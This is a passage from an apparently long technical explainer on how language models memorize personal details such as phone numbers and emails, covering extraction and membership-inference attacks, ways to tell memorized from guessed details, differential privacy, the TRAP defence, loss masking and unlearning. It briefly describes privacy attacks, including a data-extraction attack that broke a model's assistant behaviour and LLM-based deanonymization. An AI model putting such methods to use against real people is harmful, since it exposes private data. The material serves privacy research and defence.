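Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were in its training data. The test was easier than most real cases because half of all the candidate texts came from the training data. If only one in ten had, only about 22% of the texts above the same score cutoff would have been training texts, so a score above it would be weak evidence for a complaint against a developer.

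None of the 713 texts was practical to extract. Even for the easiest one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a text was in the training data and how easily they could extract it. A developer therefore can't use a membership test to find the records most likely to leak word for word, at least in models like this small one.

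The ranking step in an extraction attack is also a membership test, yet it worked well on GPT-2. Its task was probably easier than that of other membership tests, because it only had to rank text the model had already produced, and the model had learned the memorized passages in that text very thoroughly.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from each text weakens as developers train larger models on more data with fewer passes. Some recent tests therefore combine the signals from many texts to detect whether a model was trained on a whole dataset. Such a test could help a newspaper with thousands of articles, but Batkin has only one short listing.

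## Telling remembered personal details from guessed and invented ones

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about Michael Batkin with "michael.batkin@gmail.com", and the address is his. The model may have memorized it from a web page, guessed it by joining his name to a common email provider, as a stranger could, or copied it from a letter the user pasted in. Short details can also be right by luck, since a random guess at the month of Batkin's birthday is correct about one time in twelve. The output looks the same in every case, but only memorization would mean the weights hold information about him.

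When a chatbot can search the web, people can easily mistake copied details for memorized ones. A Gizmodo reporter asked ChatGPT for their own phone number and received one that had been theirs for many years. The chatbot had apparently copied it from a PDF of a public records request, so the answer is weak evidence that the model had memorized the number.

A wrong answer can still harm someone. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) describes a user who asked for a train company's contact details and received a private person's number. Gizmodo mentions a software developer in Israel who began getting customer service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number. A model could have memorized such a number from an unrelated page or invented digits that happen to be in use. Invented facts about people have also led to legal complaints.

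### Comparing with a model that never saw the record

The general test for memorization asks how much more likely a detail is under the model than under a reference model whose training data did not include the record. For a detail $d$ and a prompt $c$, the comparison is

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{model}}(d\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(d\mid c)}$$

A value near zero means that the record made little difference. Here are two invented examples:

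| Detail | Model | Reference model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address built from the person's name | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Random four-digit code | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 8.5 |

The reference model wasn't trained on the email address but gives it almost the same probability as the other model does, so a correct answer is little evidence of memorization. The reference model can only guess the code, and the other model gives it 5,000 times as much probability. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 8.5, or about 12.3 in bits, the unit Morris and colleagues used to measure memorization.

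A low ratio does not mean that a person's details are safe. The model would still give out the correct email address in 35% of answers, and removing the record from the training data would lower that only to 30%.

The result also depends on which tokens researchers score. If they average over a whole sentence, the predictable words around a code can hide the effect on the code itself. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes three cases in which an average over 20 tokens gave a different verdict from scoring the full secret or checking whether the model could output it.

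The hardest part is finding a reference model that was not trained on the detail. Nobody outside a company can retrain its chatbot without Batkin's listing, and another company's model may have learned from the same page. Researchers therefore often compare the true detail with alternatives that were not in the model's training data.

### Exposure

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure called exposure for this purpose. Schwarzschild and colleagues later used it on planted codes. A four-digit code that ranks first among 10,000 candidates has an exposure of $\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 1 \approx 13.3$ bits. At rank 100 the exposure is about 6.6 bits. Each additional bit halves the number of candidates an attacker must try to reach the right one.

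Exposure measures only rank, so a high value doesn't mean the model will output the secret. Suppose a model gives the right code a probability of 0.0002 and every other code slightly less than 0.0001. The right code ranks first and gets the maximum exposure of 13.3 bits, but the log ratio against a random guess is only 0.7. For this reason, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured recovery separately.

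The measure suits random codes because a model that hasn't memorized the code is equally likely to rank any candidate first. It doesn't work well for email addresses, since almost any language model would rank "michael.batkin" above a random string of letters for a man named Michael Batkin, whether or not it had memorized his address.

In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a model's training data. The trained model gave this number about 15 times the probability of the next most likely one, 281265117, which differs by one digit. The other leading candidates were also close variants. A wrong phone number can therefore be partly remembered, and one that differs from Batkin's by a single digit would be better evidence of memorization than one that doesn't resemble it.

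### Controlling for clues in the prompt

Many studies have counted a recovered email address as evidence of memorization. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined how many such recoveries the prompt could explain. They used three multilingual models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. All three were trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, so they could check which details were in the training data. They collected almost 49,000 records in 32 languages, each with a name, an email address and a phone number.

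For every detail $s$ and prompt $p$, they measured how much of the detail the prompt already gave away:

$$c(s,p)=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest run of characters found in both, ignoring capitalization, spaces and punctuation, and $|s|$ is the length of the detail. For an email address, the researchers scored the parts before and after the @ sign separately, left out endings such as ".com", and averaged the two scores, weighted by length. For a phone number, they compared only digits.

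The prompt "The email of Michael Batkin is" contains all 13 letters of "michaelbatkin" and, because of the word "email", four of the five letters in "gmail". The overlap for michael.batkin@gmail.com is therefore 17/18, or 0.94. If his address were mb1987@gmail.com, the overlap would be only 5/11, or 0.45, and a model that produced that address would be much more likely to have memorized it.

The researchers first gave the models the 100 tokens that came before each detail in the training text. The largest model correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.90 for the recovered addresses and 0.50 for the others, compared with 0.85 and 0.18 for phone numbers. When the researchers counted only records with an overlap below 0.5, the recovery rate fell to almost zero in every language.

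Many of the phone numbers followed a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by one or two digits. Half of them came from French pages, which contained many near-duplicate numbers.

In a second test, the prompt gave only the person's name, or the name and one other detail. Across six prompt wordings, the largest model produced 172 correct email addresses and 12 correct phone numbers, success rates of 0.06% and less than 0.01%. About 80% of these addresses were Gmail addresses, mostly built from the person's name. All 12 phone numbers were in Russian records where the email address in the prompt contained the number's digits.

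The strongest evidence comes from 16,826 records that were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the models recovered details from these records about as often as from the records they had trained on. If memorization explained most of the recoveries, the models should have done clearly better on the training records.

When the researchers requested lists of email addresses or phone numbers without giving any clues, only about 0.3% of the largest model's answers matched the training data. The matches comprised 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers, but some of the addresses were general ones beginning with "info" or "service", and some of the phone numbers may have matched by chance. Eight membership inference tests, which did not ask the model for the details, also did little better than guessing, with AUROC scores mostly between 0.5 and 0.6.

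Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated the privacy risk. Their evidence is convincing for the typical record in these models, but it doesn't rule out memorization of personal details. A few recovered details had little or no overlap with the prompt, including a Belarusian email address with no overlap and an English phone number with an overlap score of 0.20. The score also can't identify a memorized address that follows a name pattern.

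The method could miss other cases of memorization. The models had one attempt at each detail, using greedy decoding, whereas Hayes and colleagues had recovered about five times as many Enron emails from Pythia 12B by sampling repeatedly. Averages over tens of thousands of records can also hide the results for a few that appear on many websites. And the study did not cover fine-tuning on private records, which *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines.

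The researchers repeated part of the work on GPT-J and the Enron emails. The average overlap was 0.77 for the 333 email addresses GPT-J completed and 0.55 for those it missed. This gap is much narrower than in the multilingual models, so memorization may explain more of GPT-J's completions.

### Studies that do find memorized details

Subramani, Ghate and Diab report a much higher rate in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026). They hand-checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) and gave Pythia models the text that preceded each one. Pythia 6.9B reproduced about 66 of them (13.6%) exactly, and the 160-million-parameter model reproduced 2.7%. Rates were higher for larger models and for models trained longer.

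These figures count every exact match, including any that the model could have guessed from the preceding text. The increase with model size is also ambiguous, because larger models are better at both memorizing and following patterns. Without a comparison with details absent from the training data, the 13.6% is best read as an upper limit on what greedy decoding recovered from memory in this sample.

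Random secrets avoid this ambiguity because a model can't work them out from a naming convention. Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on it. Given the first two to four digits, the network completed the rest. The network had only about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole collection, and the researchers stopped training before it began to do worse on new text. They also extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on the Enron emails.

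The *Hubble* models provide an actual baseline, since each has a counterpart that never saw the planted biographies. Wei and colleagues also left some randomly chosen biographies out of both models' training data. Guessing from patterns cannot explain the near-perfect recovery of missing details from biographies that appeared 16 times in training, because the researchers had largely drawn those details at random. In the attack by Nasr and colleagues, 16.9% of outputs contained memorized personal details, but this figure is harder to compare because the model had stopped behaving like an assistant.

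These results are compatible with those of Luo and colleagues. Models memorize unguessable details when training repeats them often enough, but most people's details on the web probably aren't repeated that often. In a single answer about Batkin, a correct Gmail address built from his name is weak evidence of memorization, but a correct ten-digit phone number is strong evidence if neither the prompt nor a search result contained a similar one and the user did not try thousands of times.

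### Whether internal signals could help

No published study appears to have tested whether internal signals can separate remembered contact details from invented ones. There is some reason to expect that they could, because Cheang and colleagues found that hidden states mainly reflect recall rather than truth, and separating these details depends on detecting recall.

The closest work concerns ordinary facts. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built separate test sets for exact recall, shortcuts of this kind, guesses and ordinary text. They counted an answer as a guess if it changed when the question was reworded, and they tested shortcuts with made-up people because a model cannot have stored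 facts about them.

The researchers then disrupted the vectors for the name and restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. In exact recall, the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name mattered most. For guesses and shortcuts, late MLP layers at the end of the prompt mattered more. A small classifier using these measurements identified the right category 72% to 78% of the time in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, compared with 25% for random choice.

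This is encouraging, but the classifier may have learned only to detect familiar subjects. The recall examples were about well-known subjects and the shortcut examples were about invented people, so familiarity alone could separate many of them. The answers were also facts such as countries, which a model may store differently from a string of digits. The same study found that 510 of 1,209 widely used test prompts probably allowed a shortcut. Geva and colleagues had used these prompts to study GPT-2, so their account of recall may partly describe educated guessing.

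Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for a general sign of memorization. They trained a probe to distinguish memorized passages, such as the opening of a common software licence, from close paraphrases, and tested it on passages left out of its training. To allow for differences in wording, they subtracted the accuracy of a probe that had to distinguish between two paraphrases. The remaining advantage averaged 19 to 35 percentage points across three models, the largest of which was Mistral 7B.

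However, an untrained copy of the smallest model also showed an advantage of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained one in the same test, so part of the signal came from the network's structure and the choice of texts. Removing the direction the probe used barely affected recitation, although a detector doesn't need to find the cause of recitation. Recognising a familiar licence is also a different task from judging whether a phone number came from memory.

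Research on internal signals tied to personal details is more discouraging. Earlier researchers selected neurons or features that seemed to encode such details, and judged success mainly by whether suppressing them made the true detail less likely. To test whether this measure is enough, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on artificial medical notes. They used sparse autoencoders to select features that seemed linked to names, patient numbers, phone numbers or email addresses. Suppressing the chosen feature made the true detail clearly less likely in 17 of 36 cases. Only one case also showed a large drop in the detail's rank and a much larger effect than an equal-sized change to the vector in a random direction.

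Lee and colleagues then selected features by how often they were active just before a personal detail. Of 150 such features, 146 had about the same effect as a random direction. The models showed a memorization signal for email addresses but mostly not for phone numbers or patient numbers. Even the email signal is uncertain, because the researchers compared the true address with a replacement in the same text instead of using a model that had never seen the true address. A model can use the start of an address to help predict the rest without having memorized anything about the person.

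Researchers could test this directly on the *Hubble* models by training a probe on answers about some of the planted people and testing it on answers about others. The biographies left out of training would show what the model can guess. The random identification codes would be especially useful because the model is very unlikely to guess one correctly. To be useful for privacy, the probe would have to outperform a simple check of the answer's probability and work on names it had never seen.

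### Inferring and combining personal information

A model can also reveal something about a person without having memorized it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes extraction, which relies mainly on memorization, from attacks in which a model predicts sensitive attributes from clues in a text. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Robin Staab and others in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. The posts were in the prompt, so they didn't have to be in the training data.

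Training data can also reveal traits indirectly. Wei and colleagues planted chats in it that were written to reflect different personalities and interests, each under a random username. When they described a persona and offered ten usernames, the larger model chose the right one up to 34% of the time, but only for chats that appeared 64 times. When asked to match a username to a persona instead, it did hardly better than chance.

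Combining scattered facts can identify people who never posted their names. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that uses publicly available models to link pseudonymous accounts to real identities or to each other. The system does better than older methods, and every additional detail someone posts makes a match more likely. Developers would struggle to block it because it divides the work into summarizing, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless on its own.

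*Position* (2025), which reviews 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, argues that researchers have given memorization too much attention compared with threats like these. The risks are hard to compare numerically because extraction rates and inference accuracy measure different things. But inference can affect more people, because it also works on those whose details were never in a training set.

Inferences can cause harm whether they are right or wrong. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates false claims about a person from true ones that the person wanted to hide, and from true ones reused in the wrong setting. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of such reuse. National law allows a cancer survivor to keep their past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the disease will return, and the chatbot later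 uses its saved notes to help them fill in an insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital visits and a health-related career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk.

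## Training methods that limit memorization, and their effect on accuracy

If training never stored Michael Batkin's phone number in a chatbot's weights, the chatbot can't recite it, but it may make one up. Methods that reduce memorization can therefore increase hallucination, and before 2026 researchers had rarely measured the two together.

### Removing repeated text

The simplest method is to delete duplicates from the training data. Gan and colleagues describe two 2022 studies of this. Katherine Lee and others found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced their training data less often. Nikhil Kandpal and others retrained models on data without repeated sequences and found that privacy attacks worked much less well. Deduplication also tends to make models better at predicting new text.

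Software usually finds near-copies by comparing short fingerprints of documents, though some newer tools compare meaning instead. SoftDedup gives repeated text less weight instead of deleting it, which avoids losing information. But even a perfect deduplication tool would leave one copy of Batkin's listing, and deduplication doesn't limit what the model learns from that copy.

### How differential privacy works

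Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let $A$ be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $Y$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in Y]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in Y]+\delta$$

Under differential privacy, including a record in the training data can make any outcome of training at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The same limit applies to everything people later do with the model, including asking it questions, regardless of what else an attacker knows.

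Suppose Batkin's listing appears once in the training data, and a model trained without it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the right last four digits. Ignoring $\delta$, these are the highest chances that differential privacy allows for a model trained with it:

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^\varepsilon$ | Highest chance of the right digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
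| 8 | 2,981 | 30% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | no limit |

These are worst cases, and real models usually leak much less. Still, a model can meet the formal definition of differential privacy with an $\varepsilon$ so large that it guarantees very little.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, which might be a fixed number of tokens, a document, or everything one person wrote. If forty records contain Batkin's number, the limit for all of them together is forty times $\varepsilon$. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 2 then becomes 80, which gives him no meaningful protection, so deduplication is still necessary.

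Developers usually achieve differential privacy with an algorithm called DP-SGD, which changes how the model learns from each batch $B$ of examples. Ordinary training averages the examples' gradients $g_i$. DP-SGD instead uses

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{|B|}\Big(\sum_{i\in B} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big)$$

Differentially private SGD shortens any example's gradient that is longer than $C$, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The size of the noise depends on $\sigma$. With $C$ and $\sigma$ both set to 1, a single example can move the sum by at most 1 in any direction, about as much as the noise does. A pattern shared by 4,000 examples can move it by up to 4,000. The model can therefore learn the format of phone numbers, but it can hardly learn a number that appears in only one example.

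### Private fine-tuning and false claims

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how differentially private training affects the truth of what a model writes. They fine-tuned GPT-J, whose original training data ends in 2020, to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. They chose 231 science articles created after 2020 and 124 articles on AI topics, most of them about things that did not exist before 2020. They added 20,000 random articles because private training needs a lot of data. They chose AI articles that overlap so that a private model could learn about a subject from more than one record. Several mention the company DeepSeek, for example.

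The models then wrote articles on the same topics, and the researchers scored them with a measure called FactScore. Llama 3.1 8B split each article into single claims and checked every claim against the real Wikipedia article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports:

| Fine-tuning | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-J) | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
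| Private, $\varepsilon=16$ | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private, $\varepsilon=8$ | 31.6 | 53.5 |

On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning lost most of that gain at an $\varepsilon$ of 16 and all of it at an $\varepsilon$ of 8. The score at $\varepsilon = 8$ was slightly below that of the original GPT-J, but the difference could be due to chance.

Nearly all the differences between private and non-private fine-tuning were statistically significant. The exception was the 16 setting on AI topics, where the difference was significant when the test treated every generated article as independent, but not when it compared the worst article for each topic ($p=0.079$). The comparison by topic is more trustworthy, because articles one model writes about the same topic, such as DeepSeek, are likely to share mistakes.

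The size of the gap also depends on which model scores the text. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored the science articles, the gap was less than two points at the main sampling setting and disappeared at the two most random settings. The private runs also used much larger batches than the non-private run (4,096 sequences versus 8). Private training needs large batches, but without a non-private run at the same batch size, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from clipping and noise rather than batch size.

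Human ratings support the overall result. Five computer science students checked claims about 30 AI topics from the non-private model and the private one at 16. Both models had scored at least 50% on 15 of the topics and less than 50% on the other 15. In the higher-scoring group, the average truth rating was 0.51 for the non-private model and 0.43 for the private one, and the share of claims supported by the Wikipedia article fell from 0.54 to 0.32. In the lower-scoring group, the truth rating hardly changed (0.18 and 0.17), but the share of supported claims fell from 0.19 to 0.09. The students often disagreed with the automatic judge about which claims the article supported, so small differences in FactScore may not be reliable.

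The private models also repeated the same errors from one article to the next. When they wrote about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that develops algorithms, both private models described it as a video game and gave details of its weapons and developer. The non-private model came closer by calling it a model, but wrongly said that people use it to generate molecular structures. A check that samples several answers and looks for agreement could miss errors like these.

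Private fine-tuning did not damage what GPT-J had already learned. All the versions scored between 29.5 and 30.6 on 250 articles from its original training data. *VaultGemma* (2025) points out that private fine-tuning also does not erase personal details the model may have memorized beforehand.

### A model trained privately from the start

To avoid that problem, Google trained a whole model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy. It has 1 billion parameters, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 and a unit of protection of 1,024 tokens. Ramesh and colleagues gave it the same article-writing test and compared it with four models trained without privacy:

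| Model | AI topics | Science topics | Older Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 49.6 | 51.4 | 29.3 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored significantly lower than every other Gemma model. It scored higher than GPT-2 XL on AI topics, most of which could not have been in GPT-2 XL's training data. On science topics, the two models' average scores did not differ significantly ($p=0.75$), and GPT-2 XL did slightly better when their worst articles were compared. This is surprising because VaultGemma had probably trained on those articles and GPT-2 XL, from 2019, had not.

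Weaker general ability could explain much of VaultGemma's gap with the other Gemma models. It performs about as well as GPT-2 XL on standard benchmarks, and a weaker model would get more facts wrong even without privacy. No non-private model matches it in both size and data. Gemma 2 2B used the same data mixture but is twice as large, while Gemma 3 1B is the same size but used different data. The researchers present VaultGemma as a reference point, not as a controlled experiment. The loss of accuracy from private training matters to a developer choosing a model, whatever its cause, but the comparison can't show that privacy affects factual claims more than other abilities. The GPT-J experiment is better evidence on that question because each run fine-tuned the same model on the same articles.

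### Flatter predictions and repeated facts

One possible reason for the errors is that private training makes a model's next-token predictions less certain. Ramesh and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to make up 90% of the probability at each position. They also calculated an effective vocabulary size, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions. A model that splits its probability evenly between four tokens has an effective vocabulary size of four. Both measures were higher in the private versions of GPT-J and rose as $\varepsilon$ fell.

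A flatter distribution can leave the most likely token unchanged. On articles from GPT-J's original training data, the private models were also less certain, but their accuracy did not fall. Their likely tokens overlapped more with the non-private model's on those articles (0.71, where 1 is identical) than on the new articles (0.62). The researchers infer that private training moves probability to wrong tokens mainly where the model is learning something new. The difference in overlap is modest, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

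A toy experiment gave a similar result. Miao and Kearns had given some training examples extra weight, which broke the model's calibration and so reduced hallucination. Ramesh and colleagues repeated their experiment with 2,000 true statements among 25,000 possible ones, then added noise to the model's counts. The noise also broke calibration, but it spread probability over statements the model had never seen, most of them false. Hallucination rose steadily as they added more noise.

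They also tested how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. They trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a country called Zephyria. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data, and the researchers counted it as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%. Without privacy, one appearance per pass was enough. With an $\varepsilon$ of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At 13 or below, the model learned none of them. A version of GPT-2 that started from random weights learned facts only at an $\varepsilon$ of 1,311 or without privacy. (At 1,311 the pretrained version needed either 7 or 30 appearances per pass, since the paper gives both figures.)

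These thresholds probably don't carry over to large models. Each training pass covered only 580 short sentences in batches of 64, so the noise was large compared with what the examples could contribute. VaultGemma's batches held about 500,000 examples. But the basic pattern follows from how DP-SGD works. A private model learns facts that many records share, so it could still learn a senator's birthday, or Batkin's number if enough directories printed it.

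### What privacy requires and what it leaves open

A model trained with a strict privacy guarantee can't reliably reproduce a fact that appears in only one record, such as a birthday mentioned in a single notice. This limit follows from the definition of the guarantee, so a better algorithm couldn't remove it.

But the definition doesn't require the model to guess, since answering "I don't know" protects Batkin just as well as giving a wrong date. Ramesh and colleagues also note that a model that fails to learn a fact could write something generic or nothing at all, but they conclude that private training makes models produce false content instead.

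The paper's own counts of distinct claims, which group similar claims together, suggest a milder reading. Accuracy fell mainly because the models made fewer true claims, while the number of false ones stayed about the same or fell. On AI topics, the non-private model made 1,198 supported and 1,992 unsupported claims, compared with 1,019 and 2,011 for the model trained with an $\varepsilon$ of 8. On science topics, both kinds of claim became less common with privacy. A larger share of each article was still false.

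The experiment also gave the models little opportunity to decline. Every training example paired a title with an article, so GPT-J learned to write something about any title. The researchers did not try training it to express uncertainty, but they expect that doing so would reduce the problem without eliminating it. If a developer used only public or invented questions to teach a private model to decline, the privacy guarantee would still apply, because it covers everything done to the model afterwards. The developer would still face the usual difficulty of getting the model to recognise which facts it has stored.

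### Comparing two halves of the data

Differential privacy clips and adds noise to everything, including useful lessons that happen to come from only a few records. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tried to target memorization more precisely when fine-tuning on sensitive records. They split the records at random into two halves and train one model on each half in the same way. For every token in the target model's half, they calculate

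$$\mathrm{TRA}_t=\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t)$$

where each probability depends on the preceding text. This "target reference advantage" is the same log ratio that separates remembered details from guessed ones, applied to one token at a time. Patterns that both halves teach, such as addresses ending in "gmail.com", cancel out.

The expected advantage, averaged over all training tokens, equals the gap between the loss on new data and the loss on training data. The advantage is an unbiased estimate of counterfactual memorization. It needs only two models, although a single pair gives a noisy result.

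The researchers used the measure and three others to study what makes a fine-tuned model memorize. Their data included student essays with realistic substitutes for personal details, invented job applications, and medical cases with made-up patient identifiers. For the medical cases, they trained the model to diagnose a patient from a case description. They then removed the description and asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone, which the model could give only if it had memorized which diagnosis went with that identifier.

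Memorization was greater when the training set was smaller and when the learning rate was higher, even among models with the same training loss. The researchers could not explain the effect of the learning rate. Model size had no consistent effect if training stopped at the right time. Memorization also depended on the difficulty of the task. In one experiment, each applicant had a number that followed from other details in the application. The model learned the rule and memorized almost nothing when the rule was a simple lookup. If the rule was too hard to work out, the model could lower its loss only by memorizing which number went with each name.

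### Why early stopping protects rare details least

Memorization also grew with longer training, so the usual advice is to stop training when the loss on held-out validation data is lowest. In 35 matched pairs of runs on job applications, models stopped at that point gave secrets from their training data 2.6 times the probability of unseen secrets, on average, compared with 112 times after further training.

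Validation loss is an average, so a few rare secrets hardly affect it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed this by adding 20 questions about applicants' favorite numbers to a training set of 2,000 examples. The numbers were random and appeared nowhere in the applications. A model trained on the 20 questions alone reached its lowest validation loss after one pass, because it had nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the ordinary examples kept lowering the validation loss for about ten passes, and every pass gave the model another chance to memorize the 20 numbers. Measured relative to a reference model, the probability of these numbers ended up roughly 10 to 100 times as high as after training on the 20 questions alone.

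The same is true of a phone number at the end of an essay. The model can't predict it from the rest of the text, and the essay's ordinary sentences determine when training stops. A good validation curve is therefore no evidence that a model's training data is private.

### Penalizing the memorized part

The defence, TRAP, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for each token:

$$-\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t)+w\,\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{TRA}_t-c\big)$$

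The reference model stays fixed while the target model trains. The target learns a token as normal below the threshold $c$, which is usually zero. Above the threshold, it stops learning the token if the weight $w$ is 1, and is pushed back towards the reference if $w$ is 2. Nobody has to label the sensitive details, because the reference model is used to identify tokens that can't be predicted from the rest of the data.

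The researchers compared TRAP with more than a dozen other methods. For each one they recorded the loss on new text and how well the best of four tests could distinguish personal details in the training data from unseen ones. They rescaled the test scores so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are some of the results for essays and a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, where an adapter is a small set of added weights that trains while the original weights stay frozen:

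| Method | Loss on new essays | Memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| Loss masking, strongest setting | 3.59 | 0.52 |
| Differential privacy, $\varepsilon=8$ | 3.73 | 0.17 |
| Adapter alone | 3.36 | 0.21 |
| TRAP | 3.54 | 0.16 |
| TRAP with an adapter | 3.37 | 0.17 |

With this many details, scores up to about 0.17 could occur by chance. The loss before fine-tuning was 3.91, so differential privacy removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, while TRAP kept most of it. The adapter did nearly as well as TRAP on memorization and had a lower loss, which suggests that for essays, limiting how much the model can store prevents most memorization.

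TRAP had a clearer advantage on the 20 rare numbers. In a 160-million-parameter model, it reduced memorization from nearly perfect to chance level and raised the loss only from 0.012 to 0.015. Differential privacy achieved a similar result only at a loss of 0.05, even with a very loose $\varepsilon$ of 64.

The medical cases were harder. In Pythia 1B, reducing memorization to 0.24 raised the loss from 2.28 to 2.92, which roughly halves the average probability of each correct token in a diagnosis. An adapter reached the same memorization level with a loss of 3.11, and differential privacy reached 0.18 with a loss of 3.93. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B. However, each of these tests had only 20 memorized diagnoses, too few to rank methods whose memorization is close to chance.

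TRAP offers no formal guarantee, and the researchers did not test attackers who adapt to it. The finished model learns from only half of the data. TRAP also protects repeated information poorly. If Batkin's number appears in forty records, a random split will almost certainly put copies in both halves. Both models will then learn it, so the advantage will stay small and the penalty will not apply.

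The study judged usefulness by loss on new text and did not measure hallucination. Ramesh and colleagues found that this kind of measure is a poor guide to whether a model's text is true. Their private models often produced text with lower perplexity than the non-private model's but a larger share of false claims. A model trained with TRAP should be no more likely than its reference model to have learned a fact from a single record, so when asked for such a fact it could also either decline to answer or make one up. Running FactScore on such a model would show which it does.

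### Skipping tokens and setting neurons aside

Loss masking, which did poorly in the essay test, leaves some tokens out of the training loss. The best-known version, Goldfish loss, skips a pseudorandom subset of tokens. The model still receives the skipped tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them, so a recitation is likely to go wrong at one of them.

This suits long passages better than short details. Suppose Batkin's number takes up three tokens and the method skips one token in three at random. The chance that it skips none of the three is

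$$(2/3)^3\approx 30\%$$

and in that case the model trains on the whole number. The essay test may also be unfair to loss masking, because it measured whether details had become more likely, not whether the model could recite a passage.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025) describes a training method that tries to confine memorization of repeated text to a set of reserved neurons, which developers can switch off after training. Each repeated passage has an identifier that activates the same few reserved neurons every time the passage appears. In small models trained on simple children's stories, the loss on repeated passages stayed high once these neurons were switched off, whereas a normally trained model's loss on them fell almost to zero.

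The method depends on giving repeated text the same identifier. When half of the identifiers were wrong, it isolated memorization much less well. Batkin's forty listings could cause this problem if their wording differs slightly. Software that matches exact text would give each version a different identifier, which would spread his number over different neurons.

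## Removing personal data from a trained model

Better training methods can't help Michael Batkin if a chatbot has already memorized his phone number. The developer could retrain the model without his forty listings, but retraining a large model is too expensive to repeat whenever someone asks. Researchers have therefore developed *unlearning* methods, which change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and block the number when the model outputs it.

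### Fine-tuning against the record

Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the memorized text less likely, has no natural stopping point, and too much of it damages the model's other abilities. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a method from 2024, slows down by itself. If $r$ is the record's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, each NPO step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by

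$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting the developer chooses. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the record has become a hundred times less likely.

Neither method gives the model anything to write instead. AltPO, a related method, also rewards a plausible alternative answer. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) changes the internal vectors the model forms when processing the unwanted text. Other methods train the model to refuse. *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026) describes one from Hefei University of Technology for models that handle both images and text. The researchers replace the private answers with "I don't know" and train an adapter on these replacements. They train a second adapter on facts the model should keep, and use it to discard large changes in the first that conflict with those facts. They then merge the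 rest of the first adapter into the model.

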